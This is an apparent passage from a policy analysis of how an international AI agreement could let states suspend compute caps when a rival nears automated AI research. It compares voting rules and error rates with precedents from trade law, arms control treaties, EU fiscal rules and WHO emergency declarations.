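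Five governments reached the same conclusion within eight weeks, but this is weaker confirmation than it appears because they had not judged independently. The defence ministers of Poland and the three Baltic states had jointly recommended withdrawal in March, and all five governments were responding to the same war. They now thought they were more likely to have to fight Russia, but Russia had made no breakthrough. Mines are an old weapon, and Russia had been free to use them throughout.

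Ukraine had the most urgent reason to leave the convention, but a state that is at war when its six-month notice period expires remains bound until the war ends. In July 2025 Ukraine therefore notified the UN that it was suspending the convention's operation. Several other parties objected that the convention did not allow this. The rule makes sense for a ban meant to protect civilians in wartime, but a similar rule in an AI agreement would hold A to the cap in the very emergency for which it had wanted an exception, and A would probably declare a suspension anyway, as Ukraine did.

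### Trade law and the degrees of self-judgement

Trade law shows that a clause can leave only part of the judgement to a state. Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) allows a member to take any action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests, but the action must fall under one of several headings, such as arms traffic or measures taken "in time of war or other emergency in international relations". For decades nobody settled who judged whether an action fell under a heading. In 1975 Sweden restricted shoe imports on the grounds that it would need its own shoe industry in a war. Other members were sceptical, and Sweden lifted most of the restrictions in 1977.

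The first panel of the World Trade Organization (WTO) to rule on the clause did so in *Russia – Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit* (2019). Ukraine had complained that Russia was obstructing its exports to Central Asia. Russia answered that Article XXI was entirely self-judging and that the panel had no business examining the matter. The panel disagreed, and split the decision roughly as follows:

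| Question | Who decides |
|---|---|
| Was there a war or other emergency in international relations? | The panel, on the facts |
| Did the state act during that emergency? | The panel, on the facts |
| What are the state's essential security interests? | The state, in good faith |
| Could the measures plausibly protect those interests? | The panel, which asks only for minimal plausibility |
| Were the measures necessary? | The state |

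Russia won, because its relations with Ukraine since 2014 clearly amounted to an emergency and the restrictions were not implausible as a response. The panel added that a state must explain its security interests in more detail when the emergency is further removed from armed conflict. A later case showed that a state can fail even a minimal test. In 2020, a panel accepted that Saudi Arabia could deny a Qatari broadcaster access to Saudi lawyers after the two countries broke off relations. But it found no connection between Saudi security and the failure to prosecute a company pirating the broadcaster's programmes.

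The United States rejects this approach. As a third party, it told the 2019 panel that once a state invoked Article XXI, a panel had nothing to review. In December 2022, panels ruled against American tariffs on steel and aluminium, finding that global overproduction was not the required kind of emergency. The US government replied that the WTO had no authority to second-guess its national security decisions and that it would not remove the tariffs. It then appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which had been unable to hear cases since 2019 because the United States was blocking new appointments. The appeal has left the rulings without binding force.

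A breakthrough exception could use the panel's division of labour. An outside body would decide whether B's AI agents now design most of its experiments, and A would decide whether its security required a suspension. This resembles Article 25 of the 1936 treaty, except that someone would check the facts, which would rule out claims like Sweden's about shoes. But the ruling on Russia came more than two and a half years after Ukraine complained. If the body reviewed A's claim only after A had acted, its ruling could tell the others how to treat A but would come far too late to prevent a needless race. And if A were the United States, its record in trade disputes suggests it might ignore an unfavourable finding.

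### How much the right to decide alone is worth

The main argument for self-judgement is that powerful states will not sign without it. This is hard to test, because nearly every major arms control treaty of the past 60 years contains some version of the right. But the American position on Article XXI is strong evidence that the United States, which any AI agreement would need, is determined to keep this right. Self-judgement also avoids deadlock, since no rival, ally of a rival or slow committee can hold A to the cap while B pulls ahead.

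Defenders can add that states have rarely abused the right. In more than 50 years, only one of the NPT's roughly 190 parties has announced its withdrawal. But a state that leaves the NPT loses standing and often access to nuclear trade, and it risks sanctions. The naval escalator clauses allowed a state to exceed the limits while keeping the benefits of membership, and the parties used them in 1936 and again in 1938. The second time, the 1936 treaty had been in force for only about eight months. Because a suspension of an AI cap would be temporary and respectable, the naval record is probably a better guide than the NPT to how often A would ask for one.

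The main drawback is that restraint lasts only as long as the least patient party wants it to. Suppose the inspectors publish an estimate of the chance that B has achieved a breakthrough, and everyone accepts it. A would suspend the cap at 5%, C at 20%, D at 30% and E at 40%. If any party may suspend the cap for all of them, the effective threshold is A's 5%. If three of the four must agree, it is D's 30%. An estimate of 10% would be enough to suspend the cap under the first rule but not the second, and nine out of ten suspensions on that evidence would be needless. The parties differ only in how bad they think a needless suspension or a missed emergency would be, and self-judgement leaves the decision to the party that most fears a missed emergency.

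Releasing only the party that invokes the clause would not contain the problem for long, because states, like companies, would react to the first one to resume. The 1930 treaty allowed for that reaction by letting the other parties make proportionate increases. By the end of 1936, one British request about old destroyers had led to extra American destroyers and extra Japanese submarines.

Drafters could separate the right to withdraw from the right to suspend, which the naval treaties combined. A could keep the right to withdraw on its own judgement, after a notice period such as the four months Finke recommends, because a powerful state would take that right anyway. It would need other parties' agreement only for a suspension, which would release everyone from the restraints and let A keep the inspections. This should satisfy most of a state's concern about sovereignty, while making suspension,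 the easier way out, harder to take alone. But if A can credibly threaten to withdraw, C, D and E may vote for a suspension they think is needless, just to keep A in the agreement.

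## Requiring a joint commission or a vote

How well such a threat works depends on how many of the other parties have to give in. Under the sample clause, A needs two of C, D and E to vote with it. If the clause required all four of these parties to agree, any one of them could keep the cap in place by refusing. Political scientists call a group just large enough to stop a decision a blocking minority. The size of that group is a better guide to how a rule will work than what the required majority is called. The table assumes that all five parties, including B, may vote.

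| Form of decision | What a suspension needs | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus | No party objects | Any one party |
| Simple majority | Three votes | Any three parties |
| Supermajority of two thirds or three quarters | Four votes | Any two parties |
| Simple majority, with a veto for A and B | Three votes, and no objection from A or B | A alone, B alone, or any three parties |
| Weighted votes | An agreed share of the total weight | Depends on the weights |

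Consensus is slightly easier to reach than unanimity, because a party with doubts can stay silent instead of voting yes. A joint commission can use any of these rules, but small commissions usually work by consensus. Powerful states may refuse to sign unless they get a veto, like the one the five permanent members of the UN Security Council have, but a veto would also let them block any use of the exception against them.

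Weighted votes can have the same effect less openly. Suppose votes are allocated by share of computing power, with 35 for A, 30 for B, 15 for C, 12 for D and 8 for E, and a suspension needs two thirds of the 100 votes. A can block it alone, because the others hold only 65. B can block it with any one other party, since even if only E joins B, the rest hold just 62. The scheme therefore gives the most protection to the parties with the most computing power, which are also the most likely to make a dangerous advance.

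The European Union (EU) reduces this problem by counting both states and population. An ordinary decision of its Council, where national ministers vote, needs the support of 55% of member states, and those states must contain at least 65% of the EU's population. A blocking minority must include at least four states, so three large states cannot block a decision by themselves.

### When the rival always votes no

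The earlier error rates for five parties assumed that B would vote to confirm its own breakthrough four times out of five. Realistically, B would always vote no. If the other four each still have an 80% chance of detecting a real breakthrough and a 10% chance of wrongly seeing one, the chance that at least three detect a real breakthrough is 4 × 0.8³ × 0.2 + 0.8⁴, or 82%.

| Votes needed from the other four | False alarm if there is no breakthrough | Detection if there is one | Share of declarations that are right |
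|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 5.2% | 97% | 49% |
| Three | 0.4% | 82% | 92% |
| All four | 0.01% | 41% | 99.5% |

When B votes honestly, a rule of three out of five detects 94% of real breakthroughs and has a false-alarm rate of 0.9%. If B always votes no, false alarms fall by more than half, but the share of real breakthroughs that the parties miss triples from 6% to 18%. Under a rule of four out of five, detection falls further, from 74% to 41%, because the other four must all vote yes.

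On these figures, requiring three votes from the other four is best if a missed emergency is no more than about six times as bad as a needless suspension. Above that ratio, requiring two is better. But this assumes that the four vote honestly. A may have wanted the cap gone for months, and E may depend on B for chips or trade and vote no whatever it sees. The next table keeps the three-vote rule and changes how the parties behave.

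| How the four vote | False alarm | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| All on their own evidence | 0.4% | 82% |
| A always yes | 2.8% | 90% |
| A and C always yes | 19% | 96% |
| E always no | 0.1% | 51% |
| A always yes, E always no | 1% | 64% |

One biased accuser is tolerable under the rule of three, because A still has to convince two others. Under a rule of two, A would have to convince only one, and the false-alarm rate would be 27%. If a missed emergency is nine times as bad as a needless suspension and A always votes yes, the expected harm is more than three times as high under the rule of two as under the rule of three. Even parties that worry a great deal about missing an emergency therefore have a good reason to keep three votes.

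A second party, C, that simply wants the cap gone is much more dangerous. A and C then need only one mistake by D or E, and nearly a fifth of reviews without a breakthrough end in a suspension. B's allies can do as much damage in the other direction. With just one loyal ally, B has an almost even chance of escaping a true accusation.

### Whether the named rival should vote

If the clause requires "any three votes", taking away B's vote changes nothing, because an automatic no has the same effect as an absence. If it requires a fraction, the drafters have to specify whether B counts in the total, or they could easily make that choice without noticing. Rounded up, two thirds of all five parties is four votes, and two thirds of the four parties other than B is three. With B's vote taken away, the detection rate would be 41% if B still counts in the total and 82% if it doesn't.

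A right to see the accusation, answer it in writing and attend the discussion would protect B from a careless decision without giving it a vote. B does have a fair argument for keeping its vote. It has a lot to lose, because the sample clause would hold it to the old cap while everyone else tripled theirs, and it knows more than anyone about its own work. But it can share that knowledge as evidence without voting, and the others would learn almost nothing from its vote because they couldn't tell an honest denial from a dishonest one.

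B could reasonably ask for A to lose its vote too. If A always votes yes, removing its vote makes no difference as long as the number of votes required also falls by one. Requiring two votes from C, D and E gives the same 90% detection and 2.8% false alarms as requiring three out of four when A is certain to agree. If A is honest, excluding it discards useful evidence and raises false alarms from 0.4% to 2.8%. Removing A's vote is therefore mainly a matter of fairness to B, but it may still be worth doing because B is more likely to accept a verdict from parties that did not accuse it.

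A party could abuse a rule that excludes accused rivals from the vote. Suppose the clause requires two thirds of the parties that A has not accused. A could name E as a second rival, leaving only A, C and D to vote, and A would then need the support of just C or D. If the clause required a fixed three votes, naming E would hurt A, because both C and D would have to agree. A fixed number is therefore safer, although the parties would have to revise it when new members join. It also works when the named rival is outside the agreement. All five parties can then vote, and the original figures of 94% and 0.9% apply.

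None of this helps an agreement with only two parties. If B votes, it has a veto; otherwise A decides alone, and the clause is in effect self-judging.

### The cost of being outvoted and the cost of agreeing

The error rates cover only disagreements about who has read the evidence correctly, but parties also disagree because their interests differ. In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock gave the best-known account of how large a majority to require when interests differ. They imagined a person choosing a voting rule before knowing which side of later votes they will be on. That person expects two kinds of cost.

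External costs are the losses a party expects from decisions that others make against its will. These fall as the required majority grows, and reach zero under unanimity because no party can be outvoted. Decision costs are the time and effort of reaching agreement. They rise with the required majority, steeply near unanimity, because each remaining holdout knows that the others cannot go ahead without it. The best majority minimizes the sum of the two costs.

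In the last section's example, A would suspend the cap at a 5% chance of a breakthrough, C at 20%, D at 30% and E at 40%. If the inspectors estimate the chance at 35% and suspension requires three votes, the cap is suspended and E is harmed by a decision it opposes. If suspension requires four votes, E can withhold its vote or trade it for a supply of A's chips. Either takes time, and B keeps working in the meantime.

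These invented losses, in points, show how the totals might look to a party that doesn't yet know whether it will be in A's position or E's.

| Votes needed from the other four | External cost | Decision cost | Total | Total if decision costs double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 40 | 2 | 42 | 44 |
| Two | 15 | 5 | 20 | 25 |
| Three | 5 | 12 | 17 | 29 |
| All four | 0 | 40 | 40 | 80 |

Three votes is the best rule at first. If decision costs double, perhaps because B's software is improving so quickly that each week of bargaining matters more, the best rule falls to two. If a suspension would be very hard to reverse, the external costs would be larger and a bigger majority would make sense. Buchanan and Tullock concluded that a simple majority is not inherently the best rule, and that a group should use different majorities for different decisions. An AI agreement could require few votes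 to order an inspection of B, more to suspend the cap and the most to raise it permanently.

Their account fits a breakthrough exception imperfectly, because it is mainly about the harm a group does by acting. A party can also suffer when the group fails to act. Under unanimity, nobody can force A to accept a suspension, but E alone can force A to stay under the cap while B pulls ahead. In 1969, the political scientist Douglas Rae considered both kinds of harm, assuming that a person dislikes unwanted action and unwanted inaction equally and cannot predict how anyone will vote. On those assumptions, a simple majority gives that person the best chance of getting the outcome they want.

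Adding the harm from unwanted inaction to the table moves the answer in the same direction. If that harm were 1, 3, 8 and 25 points for one, two, three and four required votes, the original totals would become 43, 23, 25 and 65, and requiring two votes would be best. So the case for a large majority rests on the belief that a needless suspension is worse than a missed one, or that some voters will be dishonest. A party can be cautious about either mistake, so caution alone does not determine how many votes to require.

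### How three arms control bodies vote

Most arms control bodies vote on whether to investigate a party, which is a smaller step than lifting a limit. Their voting rules still differ considerably.

| Body | What its members decide | Agreement needed | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing Consultative Commission | Any question about compliance | Both governments | None |
| Executive Council of the Chemical Weapons Convention | Whether to stop a challenge inspection | Three quarters of all members, or 31 of 41 | 12 hours |
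| Executive Council of the nuclear test-ban treaty | Whether to start an on-site inspection | 30 of 51 members | 96 hours |

The United States and the Soviet Union set up the Standing Consultative Commission in 1972 to deal with questions about the ABM Treaty and their agreements on offensive weapons. Each country sent a commissioner, and the two met in private and could act only by agreement. This worked for practical matters, such as how to dismantle old launchers, because both sides wanted an answer, but the commission could not settle a serious accusation. From 1983, American officials complained that a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia violated the ABM Treaty. Soviet officials replied that it was for tracking objects in space, and the commission could make no finding without their consent. The Soviet government admitted the violation in 1989.

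The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* does not give the accused state that power. Any party can request an inspection of any site in another party's territory. The inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the council vote within 12 hours to stop it as frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention's scope. Eleven of the 41 members can therefore ensure that an inspection goes ahead by not voting to stop it. Neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in the vote. If both sit on the council and still count towards "all its members" when the three quarters is calculated, 31 of the other 39 must vote to stop the inspection, so nine can prevent that.

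If an agreement with only five parties copied this rule word for word, the parties could never stop an inspection. Stopping one would take four votes (three quarters of five, rounded up), but only C, D and E could vote on A's request to inspect B. The drafters could instead let those three stop an inspection if they all voted against it. If each did so whenever it saw no sign of a breakthrough, they would stop 73% of the needless inspections and less than 1% of the justified ones. This threshold would suit inspections, which do little harm if they find nothing, but not suspensions of the cap, because 27% of baseless requests would succeed.

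The *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (1996) instead requires at least 30 of the 51 council members (about 59%) to approve an inspection. An abstention therefore has the same effect as a no, and 22 members can block an inspection. Unlike the chemical weapons treaty, it lets the accuser and the accused vote if they sit on the council. An accused state on the council will probably vote no, so only 21 of the other 50 members are needed to block.

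There is little evidence of how either council would vote under pressure. No state has requested a challenge inspection since the chemical weapons treaty took effect in 1997, and the test-ban treaty has never entered into force. The councils' rules are useful mainly as evidence of what many governments were willing to accept.

### The EU's escape clause for defence spending

The EU already uses joint decisions to release states from a limit. Its fiscal rules restrict how quickly each government may increase spending. A national escape clause lets a state exceed its limit when exceptional circumstances outside its control have a major effect on its public finances, provided that this does not endanger the sustainability of its debt in the medium term. The state requests the release, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, analyses the request and makes a recommendation. The Council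 then decides by qualified majority and sets an end date for the release.

In March 2025 the Commission invited governments to use the clause to pay for rearmament, mainly because of the threat from Russia. Each could spend up to an extra 1.5% of its gross domestic product a year on defence for four years. Twelve states had applied by the end of April, and four more followed. The Council approved 15 requests on 8 July and the last, from Germany, in October. It had then granted a release to 16 of the 27 member states and refused none.

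The procedure divides the work much as the sample clause does, with different actors requesting, assessing and deciding, but it did very little to filter requests. One explanation is that there was little to filter, since Russia's war was real and most governments shared the purpose of the extra spending. The Commission had also asked for the requests that it then had to assess, which makes it an odd model for a neutral panel. And more than half of the governments on the Council had requests of their own. Buchanan and Tullock described logrolling, in which voters support each other's proposals in return for support for their own. The governments need not have struck such a bargain here, because any government that wanted its own release had an obvious reason not to question its neighbour's.

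The sample clause has the same weakness, more severely. A suspension would release C along with A, so C could become the second party that always votes yes, which would put the false-alarm rate at 19%. A smaller release would reduce the temptation to vote this way. So would releasing only the parties that can show they need it, as the EU does, although in an AI race almost any competitor could make that case once A had been released.

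The EU's timetable would also be a problem. The states that applied by the end of April waited about ten weeks for the July decision, compared with 28 days under the sample clause. That wait did no obvious harm to plans for four years of military spending, but it would use up about a third of the seven-month American lead that Finke estimated.

### What MIRI's draft agreement provides

The draft that Scher and colleagues wrote for MIRI in November 2025 gives control to an Executive Council with two initial members, the United States and China. The council acts only by consensus, so nothing changes if its members disagree. The Standing Consultative Commission used the same voting rule for a much narrower range of decisions. Each council member can also veto the decisions of the agreement's technical body. Other states may join the agreement and recommend amendments, but only the council can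 adopt them. The council can admit new members, and each would presumably gain a veto.

The draft has no breakthrough exception, and no procedure for suspending the limits because a rival has pulled ahead. Scher and colleagues recognise that the problem could arise. They expect that leaders may have to weigh the risk of a covert superintelligence project against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building one themselves. But they do not propose a vote on that choice. If the United States suspected that China was close to automating AI research, it would have these options:

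1. It could demand an explanation. China would have to acknowledge the demand within 36 hours and provide clarification within five days.
2. It could request a challenge inspection. This needs the council's consensus, so China could refuse.
3. It could ask the technical body's Director-General to change the limits. When inaction poses a security risk, the Director-General may immediately change the computing thresholds, the size of chip cluster that needs monitoring, or the boundaries of restricted research. A change lasts 30 days unless the council approves it.
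4. It could withdraw on its own judgement, after 12 months' notice.
5. It could act alone against the Chinese project, with measures that range from sanctions to sabotage and military strikes as a last resort. It would need credible evidence of a violation, and the council would review what it had done afterwards.

The Director-General's 30-day power is the nearest thing to a suspension. It is presumably meant to tighten limits quickly, but the wording covers changes in either direction, so a Director-General could in principle raise the training threshold to let the United States respond. The council appoints and can recall the Director-General, presumably by consensus like its other decisions. MIRI kept the power in its May 2026 summary, along with the members' right to veto the technical body's decisions. It is unclear whether a member could use that veto during the 30 days. If it could,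 China could cancel an emergency change on the day it was made, and the power would be useless against either of the two states most likely to need watching.

Withdrawal would not free the United States to race. During the notice period, a departing state must give up or permanently disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. It also remains exposed to the same sabotage and strikes as any other state outside the agreement. Scher and colleagues concede that barriers to withdrawal are hard to enforce, and cite North Korea as an example.

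The combination is consistent with MIRI's view that a second superintelligence project only adds to the danger. Consensus makes the limits hard to loosen, and deadlock leaves them in place. The combination is much harder to defend for gathering facts. The United States would need China's agreement to send inspectors to a suspected site in China, but it could decide by itself to attack that site. Ordinary monitoring would reduce the problem, because inspectors have continuing access to declared facilities and the technical body must pass everything it learns to both governments, but it might miss a hidden project. Removing the inspected state's veto over inspections, as in the chemical weapons treaty, would give a frightened government an option to try before force.

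An earlier draft from If Anyone Builds It came closer to doing this. Its council has the five permanent members of the Security Council and ten elected members, and none has a veto. A simple majority can approve a challenge inspection. The Director-General has the same 30-day emergency power, but the council must approve a change to keep it in force. If the council can't reach consensus within 24 hours, it decides by a majority of those present. Only ten members need to attend, so six votes could be enough. The council could probably use this route to relax the training limit over the named rival's objections, although the draft does not explicitly provide for a suspension. Exemptions for particular activities, such as medical technology, need two thirds of the council, and a single party can block an amendment to the main text. The withdrawal clause is the same.

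The two drafts therefore have opposite rules about who can be outvoted. The earlier one would make it easier to act against a single powerful rival, while the later one is more likely to attract the two powers that any agreement needs in order to work. By Buchanan and Tullock's reasoning, limiting the council to two members makes negotiation easier but also puts each member in the strongest possible position to hold out.

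### How Plan A would settle a dispute

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit, published a different scheme in July 2026. Axios' *First look* (2026) summarised it as a proposal to slow research enough to delay superintelligence until 2040. The announcement, *AI 2040: Plan A*, presents the scenario as a recommendation and not a prediction, and puts superintelligence in 2030 unless the US and Chinese governments act decisively.

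Plan A explains how countries would detect a breakthrough in far more detail than how they would decide what to do about it. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* says that each country would audit the other's data centres, and that the United States could be confident of having at least 98.5% of China's chips under audit. Research would be open to view. Each side could also destroy the other's computing power, but would lose its own by doing so, an arrangement called mutually assured compute destruction.

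A critical essay, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, quotes the plan's example of a breakthrough. In 2031 a Chinese company gets promising results in continual learning, which would let an AI system pick up new skills while people are using it. Chinese regulators think this is acceptable, but American regulators and outside assessors want to ban it because pre-release tests would no longer show what a system could do later. The dispute goes up to the two presidents, who bargain and threaten each other until Xi agrees to a ban that also binds the United States. Over time, countries ban the practices that a majority considers unsafe, "weighted by bargaining clout".

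Those weights cannot be counted as votes. The plan specifies no majority, chair or deadline for such a dispute, and no vote by which one side could suspend the limits or leave. The critic argues that governments would hesitate to put their economies at each other's mercy without knowing how they would settle disagreements short of destruction. One of the plan's authors replied that they had debated how much structure to impose, and that even a "relatively structureless" arrangement, with open research and mutual deterrence, would significantly improve on the present. He said they would welcome a better procedure.

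The author's reply is reasonable compared with having no agreement. Leaders who can see each other's research and talk directly may also reach a sensible answer faster than a commission would. In the continual-learning example, they agree to stop the breakthrough, which keeps the limits in place, a better result than releasing everyone to copy it. But the example depends on Xi giving way. The critic also points out that radar can detect a missile launch, whereas a panel of experts might disagree about whether a dangerous advance in AI had begun. A leader could then threaten destruction for some other purpose and blame a breakthrough that nobody could confirm.

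A breakdown could leave the world worse off than if the two countries had never made the deal. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* argues that the race after a collapse would be much faster and more dangerous, and that this matters most to people who think the risk would otherwise have been fairly low. If that is right, a needless suspension under Plan A could do far more harm than the earlier examples assumed, particularly if it turned into a full collapse. This is an argument for requiring broad agreement before anyone lifts the limits.

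Broad agreement needs more than two voters. The critic doubts that either the United States or China would let other countries break a tie between them. Both belong to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which is some evidence that they might, since neither can vote to stop an inspection of its own territory. But the American law that implements the convention allows the president to refuse an inspection that may threaten national security. If the United States kept that option for a visit to a chemical plant, it would probably want a similar power to refuse the result of a vote on its most advanced AI.

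## Giving the judgement to an independent body or regulator

A state that refuses to be outvoted by its rivals might still accept a finding by people who represent none of them. Under the sample clause, a panel of such experts already decides whether B is close to automating AI research, and the parties then vote. The drafters could remove the vote, so that the panel's finding alone lifted the cap. The head of the World Health Organization (WHO) has held a comparable power since 2007, and critics have accused the organisation of using it both too readily and too late.

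### What independence requires

The panel's independence depends heavily on who appoints it. If every party can veto candidates, A will reject anyone who has doubted its warnings, and B will reject anyone who has repeated them. The panel may then consist of people who have never expressed a view on the subject. The parties could avoid this by each nominating several people and drawing the members by lot. A single long term is also safer than a short renewable one, because a member who hopes for reappointment has a reason to please whoever grants it.

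The panel also needs money that no party can withhold. If A pays 40% of the budget and may stop at any time, a finding against A puts that money, and the staff it pays for, at risk. The threat would be weaker if the agreement fixed each party's contribution and required payment several years ahead. For the same reason, the parties should be able to dismiss a panel member for misconduct but not for an unwelcome finding.

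Secret evidence is harder to handle. A will show intercepted messages only to people with a security clearance, and if A grants the clearances, it can in effect choose who hears its case. One compromise is to clear two panel members before any dispute arises. They would check a written summary, which the whole panel receives, against A's originals. This protects A's source, but the other members have to trust their two colleagues, and B cannot respond to evidence it has not seen.

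Technical skill often conflicts with independence. Many of the people best able to judge whether B's research is being run by AI agents are current or recent employees of B or its competitors. A panel without any of them would be neutral but easy to fool. The parties could instead include them, require all members to sell their shares in AI companies and stay out of the industry for two years after serving, and pay them enough to make those terms acceptable.

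### Reporting the facts or triggering a suspension

A body that only reports facts leaves the parties to decide what to do about them. One American bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would give this kind of role to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, the bill would direct CAISI to track how well AI systems can research and develop later models. If a body's finding triggers the suspension, nobody else has to agree, and the accuracy of the finding matters much more.

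The next table uses the earlier assumptions of a 5% chance of a real breakthrough, F worth 100 points and M nine times as large. The last row assumes that inspectors' access to B makes the panel far more accurate than any one party.

| Who decides | False alarm | Detection | Average loss per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three of the four parties other than B, all honest | 0.4% | 82% | 8.5 |
| The same vote, with A and C always voting yes | 19% | 96% | 19.9 |
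| A panel as accurate as one honest party | 10% | 80% | 18.5 |
| A panel with good access to B | 2% | 95% | 4.2 |

A neutral panel with ordinary evidence does only slightly better than a vote in which two parties have decided in advance, and much worse than an honest vote. Its neutrality helps little unless it also has more evidence than the parties do.

If the panel's finding suspends the agreement automatically, that can also distort how members judge the facts. Members who know that their finding will release four competitors may ask for more evidence than the standard of proof requires, and both A and B will have more reason to lobby them. But a report with no automatic effect is easy to ignore. The WHO's power falls between the two, since its declarations have legal effects but do not oblige any government to act.

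### How the WHO declares an emergency

Under the International Health Regulations, the WHO's Director-General decides whether an event is a "public health emergency of international concern". The event must be extraordinary, put other states at risk through the international spread of disease, and potentially require a coordinated international response. The decision usually goes through four steps:

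1. The affected state notifies the WHO, or the WHO learns of the event from other sources and asks the state to verify it.
2. The Director-General consults the affected state.
3. An Emergency Committee of experts, whom the Director-General chooses from a standing roster, hears the state's views and gives advice.
4. The Director-General decides, taking account of that advice and the other evidence.

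Neither the affected state nor the committee can veto the Director-General's decision to declare an emergency. After declaring one, the Director-General can issue temporary recommendations on matters such as travel and screening. These expire after three months unless the Director-General renews them, and governments may ignore them.

### The 2009 influenza declaration

Margaret Chan, then Director-General, declared the first such emergency on 25 April 2009, when a new strain of H1N1 influenza was spreading in Mexico and the United States. On 11 June she raised the WHO's separate pandemic alert scale to its highest level, phase 6. That second step did have automatic effects, because some governments had signed vaccine purchase contracts that took effect once the WHO declared a pandemic.

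The disease turned out to be mild for most people, and several governments had far more vaccine than they needed. In June 2010 the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe accused the WHO and others of wasting public money and spreading unjustified fear. The *BMJ*, a medical journal, reported that some of the WHO's influenza advisers had done paid work for drug companies. The WHO had kept the names of the Emergency Committee's members secret to protect them from outside pressure, so nobody could check whether they had similar ties.

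The official review, led by Harvey Fineberg, reported in May 2011. It found no evidence of malfeasance and no direct evidence that commercial interests had influenced the decisions, but it faulted the WHO for the secrecy and for lacking a consistent way to describe the pandemic's severity.

The declaration was correct by the WHO's own definitions. The virus was new and had spread around the world, and phase 6 measured spread, not severity. Laboratories confirmed about 18,500 deaths, and researchers later estimated that the true number was between roughly 150,000 and 575,000. But people judged the declaration by how dangerous the disease seemed. A panel that correctly found that B's agents were designing 70% of B's experiments could likewise be accused of raising a false alarm if nothing dangerous followed.

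### The 2014 Ebola declaration

Guinea reported an outbreak of Ebola to the WHO in March 2014. On 21 June the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières warned that the outbreak was out of control. Margaret Chan, the WHO's director-general, declared an emergency on 8 August, by which time more than 900 people had died. The epidemic eventually killed over 11,000.

An assessment panel under Barbara Stocking concluded in July 2015 that there had been "significant and unjustifiable delays" in declaring an emergency. The Associated Press had reported that WHO officials discussed a declaration in early June but worried that it would anger the affected countries and damage their economies. The worry had some basis, since nearly a quarter of the WHO's member states later imposed travel bans or other measures that it had not recommended.

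A second panel, convened by Harvard and the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, wanted to move the decision from the Director-General to a standing committee protected from political pressure. Governments did not adopt the idea.

### The divided committee of January 2020

The Emergency Committee first met about the new coronavirus on 22 and 23 January 2020 and split almost evenly. Several members thought it was too early to declare an emergency, given the "restrictive and binary nature" of the decision. Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, Chan's successor, did not declare one. When the committee met again on 30 January, almost all members favoured a declaration, and he made it the same day. In that week the number of confirmed cases in China rose from under 600 to more than 7,700.

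The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, under Helen Clark and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, reported in May 2021 that the outbreak had probably met the criteria for an emergency by 22 January 2020, eight days before the WHO declared one. The panel was at least as critical of governments, many of which did little in February even though the WHO had declared its highest level of emergency. The eight-day delay therefore probably mattered less than the weeks in which states ignored the declaration. Under an AI agreement in which a panel's decision automatically suspends the cap, a delay could do more harm, because the parties would be bound by the cap until the panel decided.

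The Clark and Sirleaf panel also thought the WHO needed more independence. It recommended larger fixed contributions from member states, power for the WHO to investigate outbreaks on site at short notice, and a single seven-year term for the Director-General instead of a renewable five-year one.

### What the 2024 amendments changed

In June 2024 governments amended the regulations to add a higher category, the "pandemic emergency", which has applied since September 2025. It covers a communicable disease that is spreading widely or at high risk of doing so. The disease must also threaten to overwhelm health systems and to cause substantial social or economic disruption, and it must require a faster and broader international response. The Director-General decides whether an event qualifies, again after consulting the Emergency Committee.

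This gives the Director-General a way to distinguish a global pandemic from a smaller emergency. There is still no formal alert below a full emergency, which is what the committee lacked in January 2020. Negotiators discussed one but left it out. If the AI panel published a probability instead of a yes or no, the agreement could require milder steps, such as extra inspections, at lower probabilities.

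### How blame for one error affects the next decision

The sequence from 2009 to 2014 suggests that a body blamed for a false alarm is more likely to miss the next emergency. The Ebola decision came four years after critics accused the WHO of spreading panic, and several commentators connected the two. The WHO then moved quickly over Zika, with Chan declaring an emergency over clusters of birth defects on 1 February 2016, before scientists had established that the virus caused them. In July 2022 Tedros declared an emergency over mpox although nine members of the committee were against it and six were in favour.

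The pattern is plausible but far from proved. The WHO had also cut its capacity to respond to outbreaks before 2014, and the affected governments had their own reasons to play down Ebola. The WHO's hesitation in January 2020 would also be hard to explain if criticism for delay simply made it act faster.

Blame could move the panel's threshold away from the one the parties want. Under the threshold formula, with M at nine times F, the parties want the panel to suspend the cap when the chance of a breakthrough is above 10%. Suppose that after one false alarm the members fear for their jobs and treat another as three times as bad as the parties do. Their threshold rises to 3 / (3 + 9), or 25%. If they have instead just missed an emergency and treat another miss as three times as bad as the parties do, it falls to 1 / (1 + 27), or about 4%. If the chance is 15%, the first panel would keep the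 cap and the second would suspend it, though the parties' interests have not changed.

Protection from dismissal would reduce this effect, and so would a rule that reviewers judge a decision only on the evidence available at the time. Neither would stop a powerful party from punishing the whole organisation. Trump suspended American funding for the WHO in April 2020, and in January 2025 he ordered the United States to leave it.

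### American proposals to let outsiders stop a model

No international body can stop an AI project, but several American proposals would give a regulator or outside evaluators some of that power. The most ambitious from a company executive is the legislation Amodei outlined in November 2026, whose five principles Parekh (2026) summarises in *AI*. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally. The government or licensed third parties would test models and could block both releases and internal training. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies. A speed limit would impose a waiting period before a significantly more capable model could help improve the next one. Capability thresholds would block models whose safety and security had not kept pace.

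Amodei suggested a wait of 60 to 90 days. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress and estimated that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months. That is short compared with the extra year or two Amodei hoped to gain, but long enough to produce demands for an exception if a rival is only a few months behind.

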